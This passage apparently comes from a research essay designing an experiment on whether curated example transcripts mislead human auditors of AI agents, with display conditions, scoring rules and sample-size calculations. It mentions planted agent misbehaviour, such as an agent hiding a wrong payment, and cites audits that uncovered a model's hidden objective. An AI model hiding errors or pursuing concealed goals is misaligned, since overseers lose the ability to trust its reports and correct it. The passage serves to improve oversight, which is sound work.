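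To measure searching, no display would contain a dangerous transcript, but auditors could open any other transcript in the cluster. This comes closest to testing what prototype theory predicts about the cases left out. There would be four groups:

- The first sees five ordinary refunds labelled "typical examples".
- The second sees the same five, with a note that 164 of the 2,000 transcripts resemble none of them and a link to those 164.
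- The third sees one ordinary refund, one dispute and three harmless oddities.
- The fourth sees no examples and reads a short description of the kinds of harm an agent could do.

The similarity-coverage model predicts that the third group will be slightly more confident than the first that the whole cluster is safe, because the third group's examples cover more of it. The research on naming varied possibilities suggests instead that variety will make people expect more trouble in the transcripts they have not seen. The experiment could show which effect is larger.

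The link could matter much more than either. In the isolated version, an auditor who opens 20 of the 164 linked transcripts at random has a 41% chance of opening a dangerous one, compared with 4% for an auditor who opens 20 at random from everything not on the display. In the look-alike version, the link leads only to harmless transcripts, so the experiment should include that version to test whether the note gives auditors false confidence.

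### Detection, frequency and confidence

Each auditor could review five clusters for 15 minutes each, with planted cases in only one of them, at a random position. The auditor would not know how many clusters contained planted cases. Serious problems would still be more common than in a real audit, where perhaps one cluster in 40 has one. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so real detection rates would probably be lower.

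An auditor counts as detecting the behaviour if they describe it correctly or point to a transcript that shows it. Two people who don't know which display the auditor saw should compare the description with the planted behaviour. Vague descriptions such as "something odd about the log" should score differently from specific ones such as "the agent hid a wrong payment". The four clean clusters measure false alarms, because without them an auditor who called every cluster dangerous would appear to have made no mistakes.

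The auditor would also estimate how many of the 2,000 transcripts show serious harm. The right answer is 4, and it makes sense to score the estimate by its ratio to that number. An auditor who sees one dangerous transcript among five and answers 400 is wrong by a factor of 100, while one who answers 8 is wrong by a factor of 2. An answer of 0 has no meaningful ratio, so the experimenters should report the share of auditors who give it.

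To measure confidence, the test would ask each auditor for the probability that the cluster contains at least one dangerous transcript. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so it penalises confident mistakes most. In the planted cluster, an auditor who says 5% scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90, and one who says 50% scores 0.25. Neither has found a dangerous transcript, but the first might approve the agent while the second might ask for more transcripts. The main harm from a display of typical examples could therefore be that it makes auditors too confident a cluster is safe, even if the detection rate stays the same.

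Finally, each auditor should decide whether to approve the agent, because the experts in *EduPanel* often recognised errors without changing their own ratings. The software can also record which transcripts each auditor opens. If auditors who see severe examples open fewer other transcripts, the display is affecting them in the same way the Petri transcripts affected the AI auditor.

### How many auditors the test needs

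Suppose 20% of auditors find the planted behaviour with one display and 50% with another. The number needed per display is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the top of the fraction is (1.32 + 0.54)², or 3.46. Dividing by 0.09 gives 38.5, so each display needs 39 auditors.

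| Detection rates | Auditors per display |
|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 23 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |

With 12 auditors per display, an experiment would detect a difference between 20% and 50% only about a third of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the displays don't differ.

Comparing several displays takes more people, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. To compare three displays with a fourth without raising the overall chance of one, the company would need about 52 auditors per display, or 208 in total. Auditors can't be tested again on the same planted cases, because they would already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues note this drawback in earlier exercises with human teams, including one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

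The planted behaviours should also vary, because some of those in *AuditBench* were much easier to find than others. If all 39 auditors looked for the same wrong payment, the result might hold only for wrong payments. Dividing each group among four behaviours would guard against this, although about ten auditors per behaviour would be too few to compare the behaviours with one another.

AI auditors could help prepare the experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 896 times for each set of tools, far more often than anyone could repeat an experiment with people. Such runs could reveal that a planted case is impossible to find, or that an editing mistake gives it away, before any human auditor sees it. AI auditors could not replace the human ones, because a language model may not share people's tendency to generalise from typical examples.
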